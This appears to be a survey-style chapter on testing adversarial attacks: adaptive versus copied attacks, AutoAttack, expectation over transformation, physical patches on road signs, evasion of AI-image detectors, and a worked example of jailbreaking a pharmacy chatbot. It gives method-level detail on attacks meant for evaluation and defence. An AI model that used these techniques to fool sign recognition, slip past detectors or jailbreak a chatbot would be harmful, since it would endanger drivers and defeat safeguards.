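A defence that raises ordinary error from 5% to 13% and lowers error under attack from 100% to 50% has lower overall error than the undefended model once attacks make up more than 8/58, or about 14%, of inputs. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real comparison in which the threshold for one defence was 7.1%. A second defence was not the best choice for any share of attacked inputs, although it beat the undefended model under attack. The thresholds in this comparison hold for one particular 10-step attack, and a stronger attack would change them.

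### Old attacks and remade attacks

A tester can try the old attack unchanged, or remake it for the system as it now stands. The two tests have four possible results:

| | Remade attack works | Remade attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old attack works** | The system is vulnerable, even to people who only copy attacks. | The tester remade the attack badly, since the old one was available all along. |
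| **Old attack fails** | The system is vulnerable, and the defence stops only the old attack. | There is some evidence of robustness, which depends on how hard the tester tried. |

If the tester runs only the old attack and it fails, the system could be robust or still vulnerable to a remade attack. Suppose that half of all systems are robust, and that the old attack fails on every robust system and on 80% of the vulnerable ones, because their developers have already seen it. Its failure raises the probability that a system is robust from 50% to only 56%. If a remade attack also fails on every robust system but on just 20% of the vulnerable ones, its failure raises the probability from 50% to 83%.

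The top-right cell is a sign of a faulty test. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker. For example, a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a defence that seems more robust to white-box attacks than to black-box ones needs another evaluation.

Published defences have often ended up in the bottom-left cell. By 2018, three studies had shown that a total of 18 defences were weaker than their developers had reported. One of the three, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and bypassed seven of them. It showed that a defence can make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors. For example, a step that rounds every pixel value has a slope of zero almost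 everywhere, so a gradient attack gets no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the rounding can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient, then use the result against the real model. Adaptive testing has also shown language models to be less robust than claimed.

### The standard worst-case test for image classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may change each one within a set budget. Testers estimate it by running attacks. If a model gets 90% of ordinary pictures right and has a robust accuracy of 60%, its failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, an attack gain of 30 points. The attack success rate, counted only over pictures that the model got right without an attack, is 30/90, or 33%.

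The estimate is only as good as the attacks, and many developers used PGD with poor settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack so that nobody would have to tune anything. It combines four attacks:

1. APGD-CE is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps twice the size of the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stalled, and it resumes from the best point so far.
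2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the picture across the boundary into another class, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, keeps the ones that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

The second loss deals with overconfident models. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, has a gradient close to zero when the model is almost certain of its answer. A developer who multiplies all of a model's class scores by 1,000 changes none of its answers but can leave PGD with no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found a published defence whose gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to get a much more accurate result from PGD. Their alternative loss is the difference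 of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw class scores:

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{1st}} - s_{\text{3rd}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ is the score of the correct class, $s_{\text{wrong}}$ is the highest score of any other class, and $s_{\text{1st}}$ and $s_{\text{3rd}}$ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the correct class scores 8 and the others score 5 and 2, the loss is (5 − 8)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss is positive when the model's answer is wrong.

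AutoAttack combines four attacks, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases. For 13 classifiers, the drop was more than 10%.

"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" proposes AutoAttack as a minimum test, and it should remain a minimum. AutoAttack computes new input perturbations for every model, but it always follows the same procedure, so it doesn't adapt to how a particular defence works, as a person studying that defence would.

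RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10, the usual budget allows a change of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. The ranking measures resistance to newly made small perturbations, so testers can't use it to predict how long an existing adversarial sticker will keep working.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, object that a high score could reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack can't distinguish them. Their alternative has three parts:

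- Instead of asking whether an attack succeeds at one budget, they look for the smallest successful change to each picture. This gives a curve of robust accuracy against budget.
- They combine the smallest changes found by a large pool of attacks into an "attack frontier", the lowest curve that the pool can produce. The gap between an attack's curve and the frontier measures how much the attack misses.
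- They choose combinations of attacks that come close to the frontier with 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture. A query here is one forward or backward pass through the model.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already automated the choice of attacks, but only at a single budget.

Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combinations came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models when the budget limited the overall length of the change, and on 10 when it limited the change to each pixel value. But at the single per-pixel budget that AutoAttack uses, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average.

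The rankings changed more. Rerunning AutoAttack at different budgets on 20 CIFAR-10 models moved 17 of them by at least five places under the limit on the perturbation's overall length. The model that ranked first under the per-pixel limit was in the bottom half under the other three kinds of limit tested. A tester who compares two defences at one budget may therefore pick the wrong one for the attacker in their threat model.

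Curves also let a tester stop early. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so a tester can reject a new model whose curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000. However, the pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it misjudges defences that hide their gradients. To evaluate those defences, a tester still needs a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, and preferably a person who knows how the defence works.

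### Listing and weighting the conditions

With the attacker settled, the tester can choose the conditions:

1. Pick a unit of use, such as one car's approach to a sign or one conversation, so that the shares have a clear meaning.
2. List what varies from one unit to the next, using logs where they exist. Go through capture, model, surrounding software, context and date in turn.
3. Mark which of these the attacker can choose.
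4. Group the rest into a manageable number of conditions, splitting them wherever success or harm is likely to differ.
5. For each condition $c$, estimate its share of use $w_c$ and the harm $h_c$ that a successful attack would do there, on one scale throughout.
6. Keep a few conditions secret from whoever builds the defence. Gilmer and colleagues recommend this for image transformations, because a model trained on the test conditions may do well on those alone.
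7. Fix the list and the weights before running the attack, so that the results can't influence them.

Persistence uses only the shares $w_c$. A harm-weighted version also takes account of what each success would cost:

$$H(a) = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, h_c\, S(a,c)}{\sum_c w_c\, h_c}$$

The tester should report both, since the harm scores are judgements that others may want to replace. If the shares are guesses too, the tester can repeat the calculation with other plausible values and report the range.

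Averaging is only right for conditions that the attacker doesn't control. If the attacker can choose a setting $u$ while the rest, $n$, varies by itself, the relevant figure is the average for the attacker's best choice:

$$\max_u \sum_n w_n\, S\big(a,(u,n)\big)$$

Here are threat models for a sticker on a stop sign and for a prompt to a pharmacy's chatbot:

| | Sticker on a stop sign | Prompt to a pharmacy's chatbot |
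|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cars drive through the junction without stopping | The chatbot gives dosing advice that the pharmacy wants withheld |
| Access | None to the cars; a surrogate model at home | Can type messages and read replies |
| Tries | One design per sticker, with little feedback | Many, until the pharmacy blocks the account |
| Cost | Printing, a trip to the junction, the risk of being seen | A few minutes per attempt |
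| Last move | The defender, who can remove the sticker or update the cars | The attacker, who can reword the prompt after each refusal |

A sticker on a road sign can't change once it is up, so a fixed attack is the right test of the danger it poses. The tester should also include a knocked-over sign as a comparison, because knocking a sign over is easier. The sticker may still be the greater worry if people ignore it, since a fallen sign is more likely to be repaired. Misreading a sign doesn't always make a car fail to stop, so researchers have tested stickers on commercial traffic-sign systems as well as on models alone.

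Suppose the tester arrives at these invented figures, with harm rising in the rain because cars take longer to stop and at night because other drivers see them later:

| Condition | Share of approaches | Harm per success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 60% | 1 | 60% |
| Day, rain | 15% | 2 | 30% |
| Night, dry | 20% | 3 | 20% |
| Night, rain | 5% | 6 | 10% |

Persistence is 0.45 but the harm-weighted figure is 0.33, because the sticker works best where a missed sign does the least damage. The tester can also use the weights to allocate a limited number of trials. If 180 recorded approaches were split by traffic share alone, only nine would be on wet nights, too few to estimate a success rate. Splitting them by share times harm raises that to 30. The attacker chooses the junction, so the tester should repeat the calculation for several junctions and report the worst result.

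A chatbot needs separate tests for two kinds of attacker. Some people paste in prompts they found online, and a frozen set of such prompts is a fair test of what they can do. Others will reword a prompt until it works, so testing for them requires remaking the attack. Harm depends mostly on the request, so the tester should weight a dangerous dose much more heavily than a leaked discount code.

Suppose the pharmacy offers its chatbot on a website and in a phone app, and is trying out a newer model in 30% of conversations on each. Users choose between the website and the app but can't choose the model. A frozen set of prompts has these invented success rates:

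| | Older model (70%) | Newer model (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 5% | 10% | 6.5% |
| App | 20% | 60% | 32% |

If 80% of ordinary conversations take place on the website, weighting by traffic gives a success rate of 11.6%. But the people who paste in jailbreaks can all use the app, and once they learn that jailbreaks work better there, the figure to plan for is the app's 32%.

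## Testing a fixed attack across viewpoints, distances and image processing

Designers of early attacks on neural networks assumed that the attacker could give the model a digital file directly. An adversarial sticker on a sign reaches the model only through a camera, at varying distances and angles and in varying light, and software may then shrink or compress the image. Testers at first disagreed about how much of an attack's effect survives these conditions.

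### Printed photographs and moving cameras

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier, without adjusting the alterations to account for a camera. They printed the results on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and gave the photographs to the classifier. They held the phone by hand, pointed roughly straight at the page, in ordinary indoor light.

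To measure the loss, they took the images that the classifier got right before the attack and wrong after it, and counted how many it got right again once someone had printed and photographed them:

$$d = \frac{\text{number right unaltered, wrong altered, right again after the photo}}{\text{number right unaltered, wrong altered}}$$

They called $d$ the destruction rate. The quantity $1-d$ resembles retention, but it follows individual successes, whereas retention compares two averages.

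The table gives results for the one-step attack, which was used to make the panda picture, and the least-likely-class attack, which takes many small steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Each row uses 102 randomly chosen images. The attack gain is the reported accuracy on unaltered images minus the reported accuracy on altered images.

| Attack | Largest change per pixel value | Destruction rate | Attack gain on digital files | Attack gain on photographs |
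|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 4/255 | 46.7% | 44 points | 20 points |
| One-step | 16/255 | 12.5% | 49 points | 43 points |
| Least-likely class | 4/255 | 90.3% | 71 points | 1 point |
| Least-likely class | 16/255 | 72.2% | 78 points | 11 points |

The attack that did far more damage on digital files did far less on photographs. Larger changes also survived better. The one-step attack's destruction rate fell from 61.1% at 2/255 to 12.5% at 16/255. Each row has so few images that differences of a few points could be chance, but these gaps are much larger.

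The destruction rate can overstate how many attacks survive, because it also counts errors that printing and photographing cause without any attack. In the third row, it implies that 9.7% of the successes survived, yet the classifier did only one point worse on photographs of altered images than on photographs of unaltered ones.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried an attacker who prints only the images whose digital versions the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence. This lowered the destruction rate to 5.1% for the one-step attack at 16/255, but raised it from 72.2% to 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack. They suggest that the many-step attacks reach high confidence by overfitting to exact pixel values, which a camera does not preserve. For these attacks, high confidence on the digital file did not mean that the image would still fool the classifier when photographed.

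One experiment applied single changes to 1,000 images by computer to find which part of the process destroyed the attacks. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5% of the one-step attacks and less than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% of the many-step attacks.

Kurakin's photographs all came from about the same viewpoint, so they don't test whether an attack survives a moving camera. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) expected that it usually wouldn't. They argued in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that a car films a sign from many distances and angles as it approaches, and that an altered sign that fools the car's detector from one position would usually fail from the others.

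### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) replied in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* that the attacker can prepare for the moving camera. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), looks for one change that works on average over a whole range of viewing conditions. In the notation of a later study of image detectors, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\,\ell\big(f(t(x+\delta)),\, y_{\text{target}}\big)\big] \quad \text{with } \delta \text{ inside the perturbation budget}$$

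Here $x$ is the original image, $\delta$ the change made to it, $f$ the model and $y_{\text{target}}$ the answer the attacker wants. The loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives that answer. Each $t$ is one transformation, such as a rotation by 10° followed by a slight blur, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the range the attacker draws them from.

The attacker cannot average over every transformation, so at each step the program samples a few, applies each to the current image, computes a gradient for each and updates the image along the average gradient. Over many steps, this favors changes that survive both rotation and blurring over those that survive only rotation.

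The compromise has a price, which a linear model makes visible. Suppose the attacker prepares for eight viewpoints. Each viewpoint has its own most harmful direction of change, and any two of these directions have a cosine of 0.2, so they agree only a little. An attack made for one viewpoint has its full effect there and a fifth of that effect at each of the others. If $n$ is the number of viewpoints and $\rho$ the cosine, moving along the average direction gives every viewpoint a share

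$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 7 \times 0.2}{8}} \approx 0.55$$

of the full effect. To flip the answer everywhere, the attacker has to make the change about 1.8 times as large. The single-viewpoint attack would need to be five times as large to do the same. EOT is therefore the cheaper way to persist, but it still costs more than fooling the model from one position, and the cost grows as the viewpoints have less in common.

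Kurakin's figures fit this reasoning, since larger changes survived the camera better, although none of those attacks used EOT. The need for a larger change matters most to an attacker who wants a faint pattern, and less to one who accepts a conspicuous patch.

The attacker chooses $\mathcal{T}$, the range of conditions the attack is built to withstand. A tester who draws test conditions from $\mathcal{T}$ instead of from $D$, the mix of conditions met in use, will overestimate the attack's persistence.

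### Four ways to set up the test

| Test setting | What the tester can vary | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Collections of photographs | Almost nothing once the photographs exist | Each picture fixes one distance, angle, light and background |
| Flat overlays | Size, rotation, tilt, colour | The patch looks too much like its flat original |
| Simulators | Camera position, weather, light, traffic | The scene may not match any real place |
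| Reconstructed real scenes | Camera position, direction and zoom | Distant objects come out too coarse, and the light is whatever it was during capture |

APRICOT, the best-known collection of real captures, has 1,011 photographs of 60 different printed patches, or about 17 per patch. If a patch succeeds in one photograph and fails in another, the tester can't tell whether the distance, the light or the background caused the difference. Repeating the shoot from many positions is laborious, and on a road it can be dangerous.

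Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, put a second benchmark, REAP, in the same group, but REAP inserts the patches by computer into real driving photographs. It adjusts each patch for the sign's shape and lighting, so its results depend on how good those adjustments are.

The easiest test is a flat overlay, in which a program shrinks, rotates or tilts the patch and pastes it into a picture, as many EOT attacks do while optimising. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested how well this imitates a printed patch. They put a printed patch in an indoor scene with a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person, then repeated the experiment with the same patch pasted into photographs of the scene. The patch was meant to stop an object detector, a program that finds and labels objects in a picture, from recognising anything around it.

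The pasted and printed patches tolerated similar rotations, up to about 40° around two axes and about 20° around the third, although the pasted patch was stronger throughout. The pasted patch worked at every brightness setting, while the printed one lost its effect when strong light overexposed the picture. The camera's fixed exposure time made overexposure more likely than it would be with a camera that adjusts its exposure automatically.

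Coloured light caused the clearest mismatch between the real and digital tests. The researchers changed the colour of a lamp, then trained a small neural network to find the digital colour change that best reproduced the result. With the patch present, the detector's mean average precision, a score that rises as it finds more objects correctly, was 0.4 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the digital copy, so the digital test greatly overstated the damage. One scene and one detector can't show how large this error usually is, but they show that it can be large even when the colour settings are carefully matched.

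Simulators give the tester the most control. Several teams have built attack tests on CARLA, a driving simulator that lets the tester set the weather, the traffic and the camera's path, and repeat a run exactly. Yuan and Zhang object that people design the streets, textures and objects by hand, so a simulated junction may not match any real junction where someone would put a sticker.

### Reconstructing a real scene

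Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene, from May 2026, tries to combine a real place with a camera that the tester can move at will. It works in four stages:

1. The tester photographs the clean object and its surroundings from many positions. A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting turns the photographs into a model of the scene, made of a great many small, coloured, semi-transparent blobs. A program can then draw the scene from positions where nobody took a photograph.
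2. The tester picks one picture, the anchor view, and makes a patch for it with any existing attack method.
3. The program puts the patch into the model of the scene. It recolours blobs on the object's surface and adds new ones for the fine detail, while holding the new blobs close to the surface so that the patch doesn't float.
4. The program draws the patched scene from many camera positions, and the tester runs the target model on each picture.

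The attack stays fixed from the second stage on. The third stage is difficult because the tester has only one picture of the patched object, and many arrangements of blobs look right from the anchor view but wrong from the side. Clean photographs from other positions help rule out these arrangements, since adding the patch should not change how anything outside it looks.

The output is the patch's operational envelope, which Yuan and Zhang write as

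$$\mathcal{E} = \{\theta \in \Theta \mid S(\theta) = 1\}$$

Each $\theta$ consists of nine numbers. Three give the camera's orientation, three give its position relative to the object, and three describe zoom and the horizontal and vertical shift of the image. $\Theta$ is the range that the tester explores, and $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds at that setting and 0 if it fails. With such yes-or-no results, the persistence of a patch is the share of use that falls inside its envelope. A large envelope adds little to persistence if most of it covers settings that never occur in use.

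In practice, the tester groups settings into bins, such as "1 to 3 metres away and less than 15° off centre", and reports a success rate for each. To draw an envelope from these rates, the tester needs a threshold, such as a success rate of at least 50%, and should state it.

A high failure rate in a bin need not be the attacker's doing. For a bin $B$, Yuan and Zhang define attack gain as

$$AG(B) = ASR_{\text{adv}}(B) - ASR_{\text{benign}}(B)$$

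where the second term is the rate at which the model makes the same kind of mistake on the clean object. Suppose a detector misses a clean sign 5% of the time at 5 metres and a patched one 65% of the time. At 60 metres it misses the clean sign 70% of the time and the patched one 80%. The raw success rate is higher at 60 metres, but the gain falls from 60 points to 10.

The difference matters for untargeted attacks and for attacks that make an object disappear, because blur or distance can cause those errors without an attack. For targeted attacks, Yuan and Zhang report the raw rate, since a model rarely produces the attacker's chosen label by accident. The clean error rate also limits how large the difference can be. If the detector already misses 90% of clean signs, no patch can raise the miss rate by more than 10 points, so a tester should report both rates along with the difference.

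### How closely the reconstruction matched real photographs

To check the method, Yuan and Zhang used seven scenes, three with road signs and four with everyday objects such as a laptop and a binder. They made a targeted patch for each scene, printed it, stuck it on and took an average of about 305 photographs from different positions. For each photograph, they estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there. They also tested an overlay, which tilted and scaled the flat patch to match the camera's position and pasted it onto a rendering of the clean scene. The target was always the model they had used to make the patches, a Vision Transformer, which is a common type of image classifier.

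These were the success rates:

| Distance | Angle off centre | Real photographs | Reconstruction | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
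| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

In close, steep views, the real patch almost never worked, while the overlay predicted success in about 60% of pictures. A flat overlay keeps too much of the patch's front-on appearance, whereas a real patch seen from the side is foreshortened and partly lost. But the overlay underestimated the real patch's success rate in every front-on bin and in both bins beyond 3 metres.

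Yuan and Zhang describe the reconstruction as 99.30% consistent with the photographs, which is 100% minus the 0.7-point difference between the two overall rates. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this figure. The overlay scores 93.54% by the same measure, although it was wrong by 60 points in one bin. The reconstruction's consistency falls as low as 82.53% within single bins. With the eight bins weighted equally, the average error was 6.3 points for the reconstruction and 19.0 for the overlay.

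The reconstruction may not predict individual pictures even when the success rates agree within a bin. If the real patch and the reconstructed one each succeed in half the pictures, they could succeed in different halves and still score 100%. Since each photograph has a matching drawing, a tester can make a stricter check by reporting the share of pairs with the same result.

The reconstruction was least accurate in the two bins beyond 3 metres, where it overstated the success rate by about 70% in relative terms (42.17% against 24.70%, and 34.79% against 20.24%). Yuan and Zhang think this is probably because a distant object fills few pixels, so small errors in the reconstruction or the estimated camera position matter more. The overlay's estimates for those bins were closer to the true rates, but too low.

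The best test method therefore depends on the distance between the target camera and the objects in front of it. The reconstruction is a much better guide for a kiosk whose camera photographs objects within a metre, but for a camera pointed at objects across a street, neither method is good enough without real photographs. Yuan and Zhang base their main conclusions on near and medium distances, where the match was close, but a car has to recognise a sign from much farther than 3 metres.

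The real patches had their highest rate, 66.89%, at 1 to 3 metres and more than 45° off centre, but at under a metre the rate for the same range of angles was almost zero. Yuan and Zhang don't explain this. The reason may be that different objects dominate different bins, because seven scenes can't fill eight bins evenly. Readers could check for this if testers published results for each object as well as each bin.

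### What widens an envelope

Yuan and Zhang then ran the method on 59 scenes of everyday objects from the public CO3D dataset and 28 Waymo driving scenes with traffic signs. For each scene, the program varied the nine camera settings one at a time, with 91 values per setting and three noisy versions of each, for a total of 2,457 views. Varying one setting at a time shows which settings matter but can miss combinations, such as a view that is both distant and steep.

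Targeted success was highest near the anchor view and fell quickly as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera had little effect because the whole patch stayed visible at the same size. In the driving scenes, the envelopes were asymmetric because the sign stands to one side of the road, so moving the camera one way makes the view of the sign more oblique. The detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR failed to detect the same patched signs under different conditions, so an envelope applies only to a particular combination of patch and model.

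A comparison of patches made with different amounts of EOT puts numbers on the attacker's preparation:

| Preparation | Views per step | Rotation | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | None | None | Almost no success away from the anchor view |
| Weak | 4 | Up to 5° | 0.95–1.05 | Slightly better |
| Strong | 8 | Up to 20° | 0.7–1.25 | Much wider envelope |
| Very strong | 16 | Up to 30° | 0.6–1.4 | No consistent gain over strong |

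They also tested the kinds of transformation separately. Patches made with only the geometric ones (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) did about as well across viewing angles as patches made with all the transformations. Patches made with only blur, noise and compression had almost no success from most positions, nor did patches prepared only for a low-resolution camera. Combining all the transformations did help the patches work over a wider range of distances.

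Other common ingredients of physical attacks had less effect. A penalty on colours that a printer can't reproduce left the envelope about the same, and a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels widened it slightly in places. Larger patches succeeded more often, but they failed at the same steep angles and unfavourable distances. A penalty on the total size of the change hardly shrank the envelope either, even though EOT needs larger changes. This may be because these patches cover 20% of the object and can change it a great deal, so a mild penalty still allows a strong enough attack.

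When Yuan and Zhang made a patch for a book in one scene and put it on books in other scenes, the attack's success rate dropped almost to the rate for clean books. An attacker who wants one sticker to work at many junctions would probably have to include several junctions in the optimisation.

These experiments varied the camera but not weather, shadows, motion blur or reflections. They also tested single models that receive ordinary colour images. A car may also have radar or lidar, and an attack on it may have to keep working the whole time the car is driving past the sign.

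### Distance, angle and light in real captures

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) photographed 30 kinds of printed patch meant to hide people from detectors. They used a phone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from the left side round to the right, under five levels of light. As the camera moved back, the patches weakened and the detector's average precision rose from 60% to 85%. The patches also weakened in brighter light, which agrees with what Schack and colleagues saw in overexposed pictures. Defences did worst within 30° of straight ahead, where precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

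The study has 540 frames, or 18 per patch. Three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations, without counting angle. The data are enough to show general trends but not to map the range of conditions in which any one patch works.

In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities because people never stand the same way twice. They showed the patches on a screen in front of the cut-outs, so they could swap patches without moving anything. They tested distances from 2 to 9 metres, with the camera up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above or below.

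They also tested a blank screen and a patch of random noise as controls. As the camera moved back, the detector's confidence that a person was present fell even with no attack. A tester who measured only patched cut-outs would have attributed some of that drop to the patch. The trained patches generally had less effect at longer distances, but with large spikes in some places. They were expected to work best from straight ahead, but the results only roughly fit that pattern. Testing at only a few points would therefore have given a misleading picture of the distances and angles at which the patches work.

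Because a screen emits its own light, displaying a patch on one doesn't test how sun or shade affects a printed patch. It also leaves out printing errors. The protocol is therefore better for ranking patches than for estimating how often one would work on a street.

Bagley and colleagues also explain that attacks fade with distance partly because a camera farther away averages neighbouring colours together, which erases fine detail. They made patches from superpixels, larger areas of uniform colour whose shapes the attack adjusted during training. On digital test images, the best of these patches lowered the detector's average precision to 16.28%, compared with 24.97% for an older patch. The superpixel patches also did better at most distances in the tests on the cut-outs.

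### Images that pass through sharing platforms

Many attacked images are processed digitally without ever being rephotographed. For example, a platform shrinks and recompresses a posted picture, and another user takes a screenshot of it. In *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026) tested this situation in April 2026 with detectors that decide whether an image is AI-generated. The attacker wants a generated picture to pass as a real photograph.

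The detectors were trained on ordinary photographs and on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The attacker could change only a caption-style band across the top or bottom of the picture, covering 22% of its height, and could move each pixel value in the band by at most 16/255. The attacker optimised the change with expectation over transformation (EOT), using simulated resizing, JPEG-style compression and screenshot distortions.

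Attacking the bottom band lowered one detector's AUC from 0.996 to 0.705. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen generated image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The share of generated images that passed as real rose from 5.5% to 78.0%, an attack gain of 72.5 points. A single change reused across many images was weaker, and 34.5% of the generated images passed.

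The paper gives an accuracy of 88.5% for the main attack, but if 78% of generated images pass as real, accuracy on an even mix of real and generated images can't exceed 61%. A second analysis of the same detector and band gives an AUC of 0.938 and a pass rate of 35.6%. Both analyses show serious damage, but it's unclear whether the attack succeeds about a third of the time or more than three-quarters of the time.

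The design also leaves the main question about persistence open. The researchers simulated the platforms and never uploaded an image to a real one. The attacker trained on the same kinds of distortion used in the test, which is the easiest case for EOT. The researchers also didn't test an attack made without the simulated processing, so we don't know how much that preparation helped. Kurakin's results suggest it could have helped a lot, since compression and blur destroyed most of the many-step attacks made without such preparation.

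A tester can fill these gaps with little equipment. The tester prepares one set of attacked images made with the simulated processing, another made without it, and a third of the unaltered images. The tester then posts all three sets from test accounts on the platforms that matter, downloads the pictures as other users would receive them, and runs the detector on the downloads. The tester also records the date, in case a platform later changes its processing.

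### The test procedure, in order

1. Fix the attack. Save the exact file, and for a printed attack record the size, the material and the place on the object. Write down the perturbation budget, the model on which the attacker made it and the range of transformations that went into it. Nobody should adjust the attack after seeing a result.

2. Sample the conditions. Take the list and the shares from the threat model and divide them into bins by distance, angle, light and processing. Include some conditions outside the attacker's range of transformations, and some in which two things are unfavourable at once, such as a distant sign in low sun. Choose positions at random within each bin, so that the test doesn't repeat the one spot where the patch happens to work or fail.

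3. Measure failures without the attack. Record the clean object in every bin, from the same positions if possible. For a patch, also test random noise of the same size in the same place, because covering part of an object can cause errors by itself. On Bagley's digital images, a random patch alone lowered average precision from 100% to 92.23%.

4. Calibrate against real captures. If most of the test uses overlays, a simulator or a reconstruction, photograph the real attack in a sample of positions from every bin. Compare the rates bin by bin, and compare the matched pictures one by one. Set the largest error you will accept before looking at the results. With a limit of 10 points, AdvScene would pass in the six bins within 3 metres and fail in the two beyond, and a tester would need real photographs for those two.

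5. Report by bin. Give the number of captures, the failure rate with the attack, the failure rate without it and the gain. With 100 independent captures and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate will usually land within 10 points of the truth, and with 20 captures within about 22. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly the same picture, so count separate approaches or placements, not frames. Then calculate persistence from the bins' shares of use, and publish the shares so that readers can substitute their own.

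## Measuring the effect on the whole system

Success rates by distance and angle measure how often an attack fools the model on single images. The car's software combines the model's outputs from many camera frames before it displays a speed limit to the driver or applies the brakes. System-level success is judged by what the whole product does, so a sticker that fools the model in most frames can still fail by that measure.

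### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether stickers developed in academic laboratories could hide road signs from cars on sale in the United States. They used four unnamed car models from 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4. C1 recognises only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise only speed limits, and C2 recognises both, which gives five pairings of car and sign type.

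The team chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because each had already transferred between models in physical tests. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers, and the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better. It generated each attack using two surrogate models, the object detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With the five pairings, this made 30 combinations.

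Each combination got three runs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. The driver started about 50 metres away, too far for the car to recognise a clean sign, and drove past at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit on passing the sign. The cars displayed the clean signs in every run, so the attack gain equals the success rate.

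In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times. The other two, both against C2's recognition of stop signs, succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks transferred to another model. The published rates also didn't predict which attacks would work. RP2 had the lowest published transfer rate (18.9%) but succeeded with one surrogate. FTE had the highest (89.8%) and had fooled one commercial car in its own paper, but never worked here.

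The two averages measure different things, because the original papers generally counted camera frames, while the 6.67% is based on whole drives. The individual zeros are also less certain than they look, since an attack that works a third of the time would fail all three runs in 30% of such tests.

### Cars that memorize signs

While investigating the low rate, Wang and Xie's team found that some of the cars use what they call spatial memorization. Once the software detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and position until the car has driven past that spot. An ordinary object tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically drops an object within three seconds.

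To test for memorization, the team parked each car, showed it a clean sign at the roadside for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. They waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and drove past where the sign had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did.

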